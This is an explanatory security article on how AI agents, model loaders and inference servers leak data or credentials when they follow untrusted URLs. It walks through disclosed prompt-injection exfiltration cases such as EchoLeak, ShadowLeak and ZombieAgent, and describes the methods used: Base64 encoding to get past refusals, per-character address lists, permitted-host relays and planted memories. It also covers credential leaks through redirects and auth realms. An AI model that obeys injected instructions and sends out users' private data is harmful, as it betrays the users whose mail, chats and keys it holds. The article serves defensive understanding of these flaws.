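# Can AI agents and model loaders safely follow untrusted URLs?

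## What happens when software follows a URL that a stranger chose?

A URL (uniform resource locator) is the address of something on a network. A program follows a URL by finding the computer it points to, connecting to that computer, sending a request and reading the response. For most of the web's history, a person with a browser chose which links to open. Several kinds of AI software now open links without a person checking them first. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web fetcher, and act on the results over several steps. A model loader downloads a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), its configuration and sometimes code, and prepares the model to run. An inference server runs a model and answers requests that arrive over a network.

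A stranger can supply the URL that an agent, model loader or inference server opens. Agents pick up links from web pages, emails and documents. Loaders read file names from model repositories that almost anyone can upload, and inference servers take image addresses from whoever sends the request. This material is untrusted content, meaning text, files or settings that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Most of it is harmless, but the software has things the stranger lacks, such as private data, passwords and access to a company's internal network, and it may use any of them when it opens a link.

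### One request, taken apart

*URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the standard for how addresses are written, divides an address such as `https://files.example.com:8443/reports/may?user=ana#totals` into parts. The client, which is the program that makes the request, treats each part differently.

| Part | In the example | What the client does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Chooses the protocol, here web traffic over an encrypted connection |
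| Host | `files.example.com` | Looks up which machine to contact |
| Port | `8443` | Chooses a service on that machine (443 if the address gives none) |
| Path | `/reports/may` | Sends it, to identify the thing wanted |
| Query string | `user=ana` | Sends it, usually as names and values |
| Fragment | `totals` | Keeps it, and uses it only after the reply arrives |

An address can also include a user name before the host, separated from it by an @ sign. Scammers have long used this to deceive readers by putting a well-known bank's name at the start of the address and the real host after the @. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for the web's basic protocol, advises programs to treat a user name in an untrusted address as an error.

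The client has to turn the host name into an IP address, the number that machines use to find each other. It usually uses the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory of names. Berners-Lee leaves the choice of directory to the operating system, which may use a local table or a company's internal directory instead. The same name can therefore lead to different machines depending on where the client runs. A domain's owner controls which address DNS returns for it, can change that address from one minute to the next, and can point a public-looking name at a private address. Some addresses only have a local meaning. For example, 127.0.0.1 is the machine itself, and addresses that begin with 10 belong to private networks. If the URL contains an IP address instead of a host name, the client skips the lookup.

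Next the client connects. Under `https`, it checks a certificate showing that the server has a right to the name in the address. This stops an impostor from answering for somebody else's site, but it doesn't protect against a stranger who owns the site, because the stranger can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

The client then sends the request. The four-line example in *HTTP Semantics* opens with `GET /hello.txt HTTP/1.1`, which gives the method, the path and the protocol version. Three headers follow, giving the host, the client software and its version, and the user's preferred languages. The standard classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the request should not change anything on the server, but a GET request can still carry data out of the client in the path, the query string or the headers.

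The Referer header (the misspelling is official) gives the address of the page where the client found the link. If that page was an internal document with a revealing name, the name leaks. The IETF says a client should omit the header when moving from a secure page to a different site, unless the page allows it.

The server that receives the request learns the client's IP address, the time, the path, the query string and every header. Many servers routinely log the requested address, and the IETF notes that "URIs are intended to be shared, not secured." Whoever runs the server can read the log, so a private value in a query string is exposed as soon as the request arrives, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) illustrates. This happens even if the server returns a "not found" page.

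### Credentials

A credential is a password, key, token or cookie that proves who is asking and what they may do. Programs usually send a password or token in a header called Authorization. Servers accept many tokens without any other proof of identity, so anyone who obtains a copy of one can use it until it expires.

Cookies do a similar job for websites. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a draft revision of the cookie standard, describes them as state that a server stores at the client so that the two can maintain a session over a mostly stateless protocol. After a login, the cookie stands in for the password. Some services put the credential in the address itself, as with a long private link to a shared file, so anyone who logs the address also records the credential.

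A program may also gain access solely because of where its request comes from. Some internal services require no password because their owners assume that only insiders can connect. Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed internal address, where a program on a rented machine can collect temporary keys.

The scope of a credential depends on the origin, which the IETF defines as the combination of scheme, host and port. A client that has logged in once may reuse its credentials for other requests to the same origin, but must not send them to another server unless the login method specifically allows it. Clients typically keep credentials indefinitely, and HTTP gives servers no way to make clients discard them. Keeping credentials within their scope therefore depends on the client comparing origins correctly every time it sends a request, including requests it was not originally asked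 to make.

### Redirects

A redirect is a server's reply that tells the client to request a different address. It has a status code in the 300s and a Location header that holds the new address. Many programs follow redirects automatically, several in a row if necessary. Sites use redirects for good reasons, such as moving a page or sending a visitor to a login form.

When a program opens a stranger's link, the address it finally contacts may differ from the one somebody checked. A redirect can lead from one company's site to another's, or from the public internet to an IP address inside the program's own network. It can also make the program send content to the new address. Under HTTP code 307, the program must keep the original request method, so if it receives a 307 when uploading a document, it uploads the document again at the new address.

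*HTTP Semantics* gives different advice about the credentials in a redirected request depending on what added them. If the client software generated the Authorization or Cookie header itself, it should remove the header and work out a new value for the new address. If the calling program added the header, the client need only "consider" removing it. Agents' tools and model loaders often add their tokens in this second way, so the weaker advice applies to them.

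Many sites redirect visitors from unencrypted `http` addresses to encrypted `https` ones. A draft from the IETF (2026) points out that this redirect comes too late to protect programs that log in with each request, because they have already exposed their credentials to the network by sending them unencrypted.

### How an agent comes to open a link

An agent works in a loop. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, known as ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"). The model produces intermediate reasoning and then a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then produces its next step.

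The address can enter at almost any turn of this loop. The user may paste it, a search tool may return it, or the agent may read it in a page or an email. The model can also write a new address by combining pieces of its context. Some assistants fetch a preview of any link in the conversation before the model takes any action, which adds the page's title and description to the context.

Lan and colleagues describe an attacker who controls some public web content but cannot change the agent's code, intercept encrypted traffic or insert messages into the chat. This attacker may not need their own site, because a compromised advertising network or a comment field on someone else's page can carry the attacker's text.

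What the stranger could gain depends on the agent. An agent's context holds the conversation, any documents it has opened and any keys a user has pasted in. Many agents also have connectors, which are authorised links to accounts such as email or file storage. A well-built connector keeps its token in the tool's code, where the model never reads it, so the model cannot repeat the token but can still make the tool use it. Similarly, an agent that controls a logged-in browser can use the user's cookies without reading them.

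### How a loader turns a name into files

To run a published model, a person usually types a short name in the form `organisation/model`. The loader expands the name into URLs on a hosting service such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and can attach the user's access token to reach private repositories.

The loader first downloads a small configuration file that states the model's architecture (the number, width and type of its layers). It matches the architecture to code it already has and builds an empty model. Then it fetches the weights, which for a large model fill many files listed in an index file. Other files describe how to split text into the pieces that the model reads.

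If the loader has no code for a model's architecture, the configuration can name Python files, in the same repository or another one, that the loader can download and run. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used loading library, has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is meant to let the user decide whether to allow this. Older weight files often use pickle, a Python format whose full reader can also run code as it loads. The newer safetensors format was designed to hold only numbers and their labels.

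The stranger can influence the loader through both the repository's name and whatever the files inside it point to. The hosting token is accessible during the downloads. If code from the repository runs, it normally has the same permissions as the loader. On a developer's laptop or a training machine, those can include access to cloud keys, private source code and other people's data.

### How an inference server fetches a picture

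When a model accepts images, a request to its inference server can include either the image itself or a URL for the server to download it from. Sending a URL is convenient, but it lets anyone who can send a request choose an address for the server to contact. The sender may be a customer of one of the operator's customers.

The server downloads the file from the URL, decodes it and passes the result to the model. The download happens before the model runs, so the model doesn't decide whether to fetch the file. The server connects from its own network, often in a data centre alongside databases, other servers and a cloud metadata service. vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, has had flaws in this download step.

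### Three names from security research

Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a model treats as an instruction. Researchers call it "indirect" when the text comes from outside material rather than from the user. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe page, and the agent obeys a hidden line on the page telling it to find the user's home address in their email and include it in a link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications combining a developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, without a reliable boundary between them.

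Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request the attacker chose, often to an internal address. For example, a photo-printing site might let customers submit the address of a picture for its server to fetch. An attacker could submit the address of the company's staff database instead. The firewall would block a request from the attacker's computer, but it lets the server's request through.

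A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The textbook case is a compiler that had permission to write to its owner's billing records. A user who lacked that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Nothing in the request distinguished the user's authority from the compiler's.

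In SSRF, the server is a confused deputy whose authority comes from its place in the network. Lan and colleagues apply both ideas to agents, except that the attacker writes text that leads the model to produce the address instead of setting it directly. They consider this more powerful than ordinary SSRF because the attacker does not need to know the tool's input format, and plain language works across many tools. The attack does reach more tools, but it is less reliable, because a model may ignore the text and carry on with its task, such as writing a summary, whereas a server with an SSRF flaw fetches what the attacker asks for every time.

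### Four failures

Following an untrusted URL can do harm in four ways. The request can leak private data in the URL itself. The client can send credentials to the wrong host. The request can reach an internal address that the stranger could not reach directly. The software can also follow instructions in the content it fetches, or execute that content as code.

Fetching a URL can leak private data if the address contains it. A link written entirely by a stranger contains only what the stranger already knew, so something on the victim's side has to read the secret and write it into the address. A conventional fetcher does not compose addresses from the data available to it, but a language model can if text in its context leads it to. Code from a repository can also do this if a loader accepts the file and runs it.

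Fetched content likewise takes effect only if the software accepts it and then follows or executes it. In an agent, the language model interprets the content, so the attacker has to find wording that gets the model to follow the instructions. In a model loader, the Python runtime or a file reader interprets the content, so the attacker needs the loader to treat the file as trusted.

A program can send credentials to the wrong host or connect to an internal address even if it contains no language model, and both problems are older than language models. A few lines of code determine which headers to attach to a request. If they compare hosts carelessly or don't account for redirects, the client sends the token to the wrong host. The client reaches an internal address when it looks up a hostname, gets a private IP address and connects to it.

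An engineer can write down the correct rule for attaching a token, test the code against it and expect the same result each time. No comparable rule determines whether a model will follow an instruction on a web page, so researchers have to run the attack many times and count how often it succeeds.

One link can also cause several failures in sequence. Text on a page leads an agent to open an address on the attacker's server, the server replies with a redirect to a machine inside the company, and the fetch tool's code follows it. The model's only mistake was choosing to open the first address, which looked ordinary.

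## How can the requested address carry private data out?

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to her mailbox and asks it to summarise the day's messages. One message comes from a stranger, who has added instructions for the assistant in white letters on a white background. The leak then takes five steps:

1. The assistant reads the messages, so its context holds the user's private mail and the stranger's instructions side by side.
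2. The model follows the instructions and picks out something private, say the code in a password-reset email.
3. It writes an address on the stranger's server with the code inside, such as `https://stats.example/dot.png?d=305118`.
4. A piece of software requests that address.
5. The stranger opens the server's log and reads the code.

The user still gets her summary. As OpenAI points out, the request can happen in the background, so she may never learn of it. The model can leak the code this way without mentioning it in the chat.

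The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, suggested that subdomains and file names could hide the secret as well as the query string. A subdomain leaks the secret before the client connects to the web server, because the DNS lookup passes the host name to whoever runs the domain's name server. Attackers often have the model encode the secret first, commonly in Base64, which rewrites any data using 64 plain characters. Anyone can reverse Base64 without a key, but a filter that looks for readable names or phone numbers will miss the encoded versions.

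Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Most fixes that vendors have tried target step 4, where the data leaves, and the model remains as easy to mislead as before. The request at step 4 may come from the user's browser, a messaging service or the AI company's own servers, and a fix for one of these does not block the other two.

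### Images in the reply

Chat assistants format their replies in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. If a reply contains Markdown for an image, the chat page turns it into a web image, and the browser immediately fetches it to display it. The assistant doesn't need a web tool for this, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

Roman Samoilenko published an early description of this attack in April 2023, according to *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023). He used a one-pixel image. To get his instructions into the chat, he built a web page that added them to any text a visitor copied, so the visitor unknowingly pasted them into ChatGPT.

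The same month, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft and OpenAI. He had found it in Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read the page a user was visiting. His account, Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, describes a test in which text on the page took over the assistant; a user comment or an advertisement would have been enough. The instructions took effect after two turns of conversation, when Bing Chat added an image whose address held an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. The user only had to open the page and start chatting. In this demonstration the data went to Rehberger's own server, and he reports no theft by anyone else.

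Vendors responded to this flaw in different ways. Anthropic took two weeks in July 2023 to stop its Claude assistant from loading images automatically, after which users had to click "Show Image", according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains in its coding assistant, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, which lists Google Bard, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among the earlier products with the same flaw. OpenAI's first decision on Rehberger's report was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

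Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat was a Content-Security-Policy, a header that lists the hosts from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser enforces the list, so the model's output can't change it. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from only four hosts, all under bing.com, and Rehberger's old tests stopped working. He dates the fix to May 2023 in a later retrospective, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but he wrote at the time that Microsoft notified him on 15 June.

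A policy of this kind controls which host the browser contacts but not what that host does next. Some of Microsoft's hosts would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked.

### Permitted hosts that fetch for strangers

Aim Labs, a security research group, found one of these hosts while attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their company's email, files and Teams chats. It reported the flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing instructions for the model. When the victim later asked Copilot about a work topic, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material, which put the instructions into the model's input. Aim Labs repeated the instructions under headings such as leave of absence and staff onboarding so that the email would match many different questions.

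*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how three defences failed. The first was a classifier meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs worded the email as if it were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its replies. Its filter recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address follows the link text, but missed another form that puts the address on a separate line. It also missed images written in that second form.

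The remaining obstacle was the Content-Security-Policy, which stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's host. It would also have blocked a redirect there from a permitted host. Aim Labs therefore searched the permitted hosts for a service that would fetch the attacker's URL itself. A SharePoint service did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did so without that condition. When the browser requested an image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using a URL that contained the secret.

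EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any mail and files Copilot had retrieved. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or a message, although the victim did have to ask Copilot something. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) records no exploitation outside research.

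A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, described an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that used Bing as the relay (CVE-2026-42824). The page accepts a search query as part of its address, and Copilot treated the query as an instruction. An attacker could therefore put the injection in a link to Microsoft's own site, which phishing filters let through, and didn't need to plant an email for Copilot to find.

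Once the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote the title of an email into an image address. Microsoft had also made the search page wrap Copilot's output as code, so that the browser would show it as text instead of loading the image. But the browser displays a reply as it arrives, and the page added the wrapping only after Copilot had finished its reply. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

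The request went to Bing's search-by-image feature, which downloads a picture from a given address to analyse it. The browser's policy allowed requests to Bing but did not apply to Bing's servers, which then requested the attacker's address with the email title in it. Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat had allowed the same host.

Varonis demonstrated the leak with email titles, which often contain one-time login codes. An attacker could also have reached message contents, meeting details and any company file that Copilot had indexed and the victim could open. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, although its numerical score is only 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft confirms that the attack requires the victim to act, lists the flaw as not exploited and says it has fixed the flaw for everyone. Because Microsoft runs both Copilot and Bing,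 it could look for real attacks more easily than Varonis could, but it doesn't explain in the record how it checked.

Varonis concludes from the case that data could leave through any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses. A list of permitted hosts is therefore harder to maintain than it looks, because whoever adds a host has to know every service that runs on it, including services its owner adds later.

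### OpenAI's check on each address

OpenAI introduced its first countermeasure in December 2023, about eight months after Rehberger's report and one day after he extracted a consenting user's conversation in a live demonstration. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains that ChatGPT's web page sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe` and loaded the image only if the service classified the address as safe.

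Microsoft's policy was a list that anyone could read in the browser, but OpenAI's service judged each address by unpublished criteria, so Rehberger had to probe it. Some images from arbitrary domains still loaded. He then tried 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. He could find no reason why it accepted the address for "a" but rejected the one for "d". He leaked the word "hi" by requesting one image per letter.

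This was slow, and OpenAI could have noticed it in the service's logs. A larger gap was that each ChatGPT app had to call the service itself. The iPhone app did not, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger suggested doing the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every app, and limiting the number of images in a reply. He later found that the macOS app also lacked the check.

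In August 2025 he published a way to take much more. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that when a user asked ChatGPT to process a web page or PDF, whoever wrote the document could obtain the user's past chats and the facts ChatGPT had stored about them. According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, the check accepted images from a Microsoft cloud storage domain. Anyone can rent space there and turn on logging, so the attacker didn't need to find a relay.

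OpenAI tightened the check around that time. In November 2025 the security company Tenable published another way past it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ChatGPT treated bing.com as safe and the researchers used Bing's advertising links to disguise a malicious address. Tenable says the flaws it found put users' memories and chat history at risk, in some cases when the user had only asked ChatGPT a question. Rehberger and Tenable both describe research findings, not known thefts.

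### Link previews in messaging apps

Slack, Discord and Telegram can fetch a link in a message to show a title and picture below it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains how this can leak data from any chatbot that posts in such an app and has access to private data. An injection gets the bot to post a link containing the private data, and the app's preview system requests the link. The AI company's own chat page isn't involved, so its browser policy and image checks don't apply. Even a bot with no web access can leak data this way, because it only has to post a message.

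In 2026, the security company PromptArmor tested this route by building a public website where people could try their own agents. The site records preview requests and shows the data sent with each one. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular agent that users can talk to through messaging apps, leaked data through Telegram with its default settings. The request went out as soon as the agent's message appeared, without a click. An example log from the site shows a name and an API key (a credential that programs use to access a service), but the same route could carry anything sensitive that the agent knew about the user. PromptArmor reports no real theft outside its tests.

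OpenClaw's users can turn Telegram previews off with one line in a configuration file. On Slack, the program that posts a message can disable its preview. With previews off, a malicious link can still appear, but someone has to click it before the data leaves. But the agent's developer or user has to know about the problem and change a setting in another company's product. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let people turn previews off for individual chats and channels, so that they can keep previews in conversations with each other.

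### Requests from the AI company's own servers

An agent with a fetch tool can send the request itself. In 2025 the security company Radware tested this on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report, and that users can connect to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins with an email containing hidden instructions. In the test, the agent took an employee's name and home address from a second email in the same inbox.

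The researchers first made a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, which the agent recognised and refused. When their email named the browsing tool and urged the agent to keep trying, the agent sometimes opened the address but would not put a readable name and home address into the link. The attack worked when the researchers had the agent encode the details first, on the pretext that this would keep them secure. The browsing tool then received an address containing the personal details as an unreadable string.

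Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Its advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), also reports that a simple instruction with a plain address had worked about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals in the longer account. Neither document gives the number of runs. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it reports that OpenAI confirmed and fixed the flaw.

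The earlier fixes couldn't stop ShadowLeak because they restricted what loaded on the user's screen. In ShadowLeak, the browsing tool made the request from OpenAI's servers, and Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses it could open. The user only had to ask Deep Research for research on their inbox to trigger the attack. Radware expected the same method to work on other sources connected to Deep Research, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub.

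Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware describes only its own tests. If someone else had used the flaw, the victim's employer would have had little chance of finding out, because the request never crossed the employer's network and the evidence would be in OpenAI's records.

### Choosing an address instead of writing one

OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open a link only exactly as it found it, even when explicitly told to add something. This stopped ChatGPT from writing a secret into a link, but it still chose which links to open and in what order, and an attacker could learn something from those choices.

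Zvika Babo, a Radware researcher, gave ChatGPT a list of complete addresses on one server, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. Following instructions in an email, ChatGPT found something private and opened the addresses that spelled it out. The server's log recorded the text one character at a time, even though ChatGPT had not changed any of the links.

A longer list of addresses lets each request reveal more, up to log₂ N bits for N addresses. Babo's 37 addresses allow about 5.2 bits per request, which is one character. With a thousand addresses, one for every three-digit group, an attacker could get a six-digit login code from two requests.

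Requests can arrive out of order, so Babo also made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. An "a" in first place had a different address from an "a" in fourth place. A block of ten characters needs 260 addresses for the letters and 100 for the digits. Rehberger had noted in 2023 that a browser keeps copies of what it has fetched, so a repeated letter might never reach the server a second time. Separate sets of addresses also help with this problem, because no address has to appear twice in a block.

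Rehberger had already spelled out text with fixed addresses in December 2023, when OpenAI's image check let through nine of 36 characters. OpenAI later banned altering links, but this method still worked in the browsing tool, and far better than before. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports, reproduced the attack after Babo submitted an improved version.

ZombieAgent could reach data in connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history and stored memories. In the email version, the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail. In another version, the user shared a file that contained the instructions.

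Babo also used a shared file to make the leak permanent. OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two rules. A chat that used a connector could not also use ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT could not open a stranger's address stored in memory. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. So his file planted a memory that made ChatGPT read a certain email before answering any message, and the email contained the addresses. Another version collected contacts from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same email.

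All of this was a demonstration, and Radware reports no real victims. Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, Bugcrowd confirmed it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a public index or the user had supplied it in the chat, according to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. An attacker can no longer use a list of new addresses that nobody else has seen. But Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, one for each letter and digit. Rehberger proposes that the agent should never visit the same address twice in a session, which would stop an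 attacker from reusing a page whenever a letter recurs. Babo's numbering would get around that too, but the attacker would need 360 indexed pages instead of 36 for a ten-character block of letters and digits.

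## When does a client send its own credentials to the wrong host?

In the leaks described so far, a model had to find something private and write it into an address. Client software can also leak a secret that no model has read. Programs attach passwords, tokens and keys to their requests automatically, so a stranger who can change where a request goes may receive them. The new address can come from a server's reply, a redirect or a settings file.

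### A registry that names its own login server

Ollama is a popular program for downloading and running open models on one's own computer. It fetches them from a registry, a server that stores models and supplies their files. Some registries leave logins to a separate token server, and the client learns where that server is during the download:

1. The client asks the registry for a model.
2. The registry answers with status code 401, meaning that the client must log in. A header in the reply, WWW-Authenticate, contains an address called the realm.
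3. The client contacts the realm address, proves who its user is and receives a token.
4. The client goes back to the registry with the token and downloads the model.

The registry chooses the realm address, so a hostile registry can name any server. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-51471*, Ollama followed this address without checking that it belonged to the same domain as the original request, which could expose authentication tokens to a third party. NVD's *CVE-2025-51471 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that an attacker could use the flaw to bypass access controls.

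According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-51471*, the attacker needs no account, but a user has to pull a model from the attacker's server. Wiz also mentions a demonstration by Gecko Security that captured a token. On a badly configured machine, someone other than the owner may start the download. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that attackers already send exposed Ollama servers requests to download models from the attackers' own hosts. Those requests only tested whether the server would connect, but on a vulnerable version the same kind of request could presumably start the login exchange too.

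The flaw's severity score is 6.9 out of 10, or medium. *CVE-2025-51471* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high. The overall score is lower because the attack is complex and the victim has to take part.

The safe versions are harder to establish. The CVE lists only Ollama 0.6.7, and after an update in October 2026, OSV still listed only that version, with no fix. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-x9hg-5q6g-q3jr* (2025) reproduces, covers every version up to 0.9.6 and also lists no patched release. GitLab's *CVE-2025-51471* (2025) covers the same range and still listed no available solution in May 2026.

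Other databases list different fixed versions. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-51471* (2025) recommends Ollama 0.14.3. The release notes for 0.13.4 to 0.14.3, in *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.14.3*, don't mention the flaw. Snyk's *CVE-2025-51471 Affecting ollama package* (2026) lists 0.12.10-r0, but this applies to a separate build of Ollama by the company Chainguard.

Pull request 10750 addresses the flaw by making Ollama compare the realm's domain with the service's domain, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-51471*. Wiz says the fix has been implemented but doesn't name a release that contains it. Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so an up-to-date copy is outside every affected range in these databases. This suggests that current copies include the fix, though a statement from Ollama would be stronger evidence.

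### Why the hosts do not have to match

A client that refused every realm on a different host from the registry would be unable to log in to some legitimate registries. Docker Hub, the best-known registry for containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run), serves files from `registry-1.docker.io` and handles logins at `auth.docker.io`. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55170* (2026) gives this example and concludes that a realm on another public host is not in itself a vulnerability.

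Comparing only the last part of the name, `docker.io`, would work for Docker Hub but not for Nvidia's registry. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Nvcr.io advertises a different token realm after a token expires*, shows the registry at `nvcr.io` first directing the client to a token server on its own host. After the token expired, about ten minutes later, the registry directed the client to `authn.nvidia.com`. A client can't tell from these two host names that they belong to the same company.

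The comparison can also pass when it shouldn't. In the Ollama attack, the victim downloads from the attacker's registry, and the attacker can put a token server on the same domain so that the realm matches the registry. If the client uses one credential for every registry, the attacker still receives it. The client needs to check whether the token server belongs to the organisation that issued the credential, and it can't do that by comparing two addresses that the attacker supplied.

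Distribution, a toolkit for running container registries, had a related flaw. It can act as a cache that fetches from another registry with a login the operator has configured. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33540*, versions before 3.1.0 took the realm URL from the other registry's reply and sent the login there without checking that its host matched the registry's. They used basic authentication, which transmits the user name and password, so an attacker who controlled the other registry or intercepted the connection to it could obtain both.

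The second is oras-go, a library for working with registries. OSV's *CVE-2026-48978* reports that versions before 2.6.1 would follow a realm to an internal address, including the one where cloud providers serve machine credentials, or from an encrypted registry to an unencrypted token server. Positive Technologies describes these two patterns as never legitimate, and rates the flaw at only 2.1 out of 10. Both are easy to forbid because a program can recognise them from the address alone, but forbidding them does not block a realm on an attacker's ordinary, encrypted public website.

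### Credentials that survive a redirect

A redirect can move a credential without any login exchange, and the web standard is most lenient about credentials that the calling program supplied.

The standard HTTP client in the Go programming language strips the Authorization header when a redirect leads to another host, but a program that uses the client can still undo this protection. In *Bind explicit credentials to the host they were configured for*, the developer Soph found this problem in git-sync, a tool that copies code repositories between servers. With an optional setting turned on, git-sync remembered the host to which a server had redirected its first request and sent later requests straight there. Go's client removed the token from the redirected request, but git-sync attached it again to the later ones. Go's client didn't remove it from those because they were new requests, not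 redirects.

An attacker could have stolen the token without running the original server, by using an open redirect (a page on an honest site that forwards visitors to any address in the link), setting up a hostile mirror, or intercepting an unencrypted connection. Soph notes that the token for the receiving repository usually allows writing, so a thief could have changed the code there as well as read it.

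Clients also differ on what counts as the same host. The Python package installer uv keeps a credential only if the scheme, host and port all match, according to a comment in its source file *realm.rs* on docs.rs. According to the same comment, Requests, a widely used Python library, departs from the standard by also keeping the credential when a redirect goes from `http` to `https`. That exception does little extra harm if the host stays the same, because the client has already sent the credential over unencrypted `http`.

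The repaired git-sync sends a credential to the host the user named and to its subdomains. This suits a company that runs all its own subdomains. It is riskier on a service that gives subdomains to customers, because a stranger could rent one that qualifies to receive the credential.

These rules mostly concern the standard Authorization header. Many services expect their key in a custom header, which a general-purpose client can't identify as secret. Unless the calling program removes that header, the client may send the key to the redirect target.

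Model downloads routinely involve redirects because hosting services such as Hugging Face keep large weight files on separate storage hosts. The hosting service usually checks the user's token, then redirects the client to a signed address on the storage host, which includes a temporary signature proving permission to download that file. The storage host doesn't need the token, so the client can drop it when the host changes and the download still works. The signed address is itself a credential for that file until it expires.

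### A project file that moves the service

A redirect changes the destination after the client has sent a request. A setting can change it before the first request, in which case the client detects no change of host.

Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder, so that everyone working on the project shares them. One of those settings, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, is the address of the service that runs the model. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe a flaw they discovered while studying the program's traffic for the security company Check Point. They had changed the address to pass requests through a monitoring tool on their own machine. Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered its opening question about whether they trusted the folder, and every request contained their full API key.

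An attacker could therefore publish a project whose settings file named the attacker's server (CVE-2026-21852). If a developer copied the project and started Claude Code in its folder, Claude Code would send the key before the developer could decline to trust the folder. The early requests also seemed to include file names and descriptions of recent code changes.

The file could reach a victim through an attractive free project, a proposed change to an existing one, or a colleague's compromised account. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that developers tend to treat settings files as background information and review them less carefully than code.

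A thief could use the key to run Claude at the owner's expense and to reach other people's files. Anthropic lets teams group their keys into workspaces with shared file storage, and any key in a workspace can work with every file stored there. The service blocks downloads of files uploaded by users but allows downloads of files created by Claude. The researchers used the key to ask Claude to copy an uploaded file under a new name, then downloaded the identical copy. A thief could also delete shared files, add false ones or fill the 100 GB of storage.

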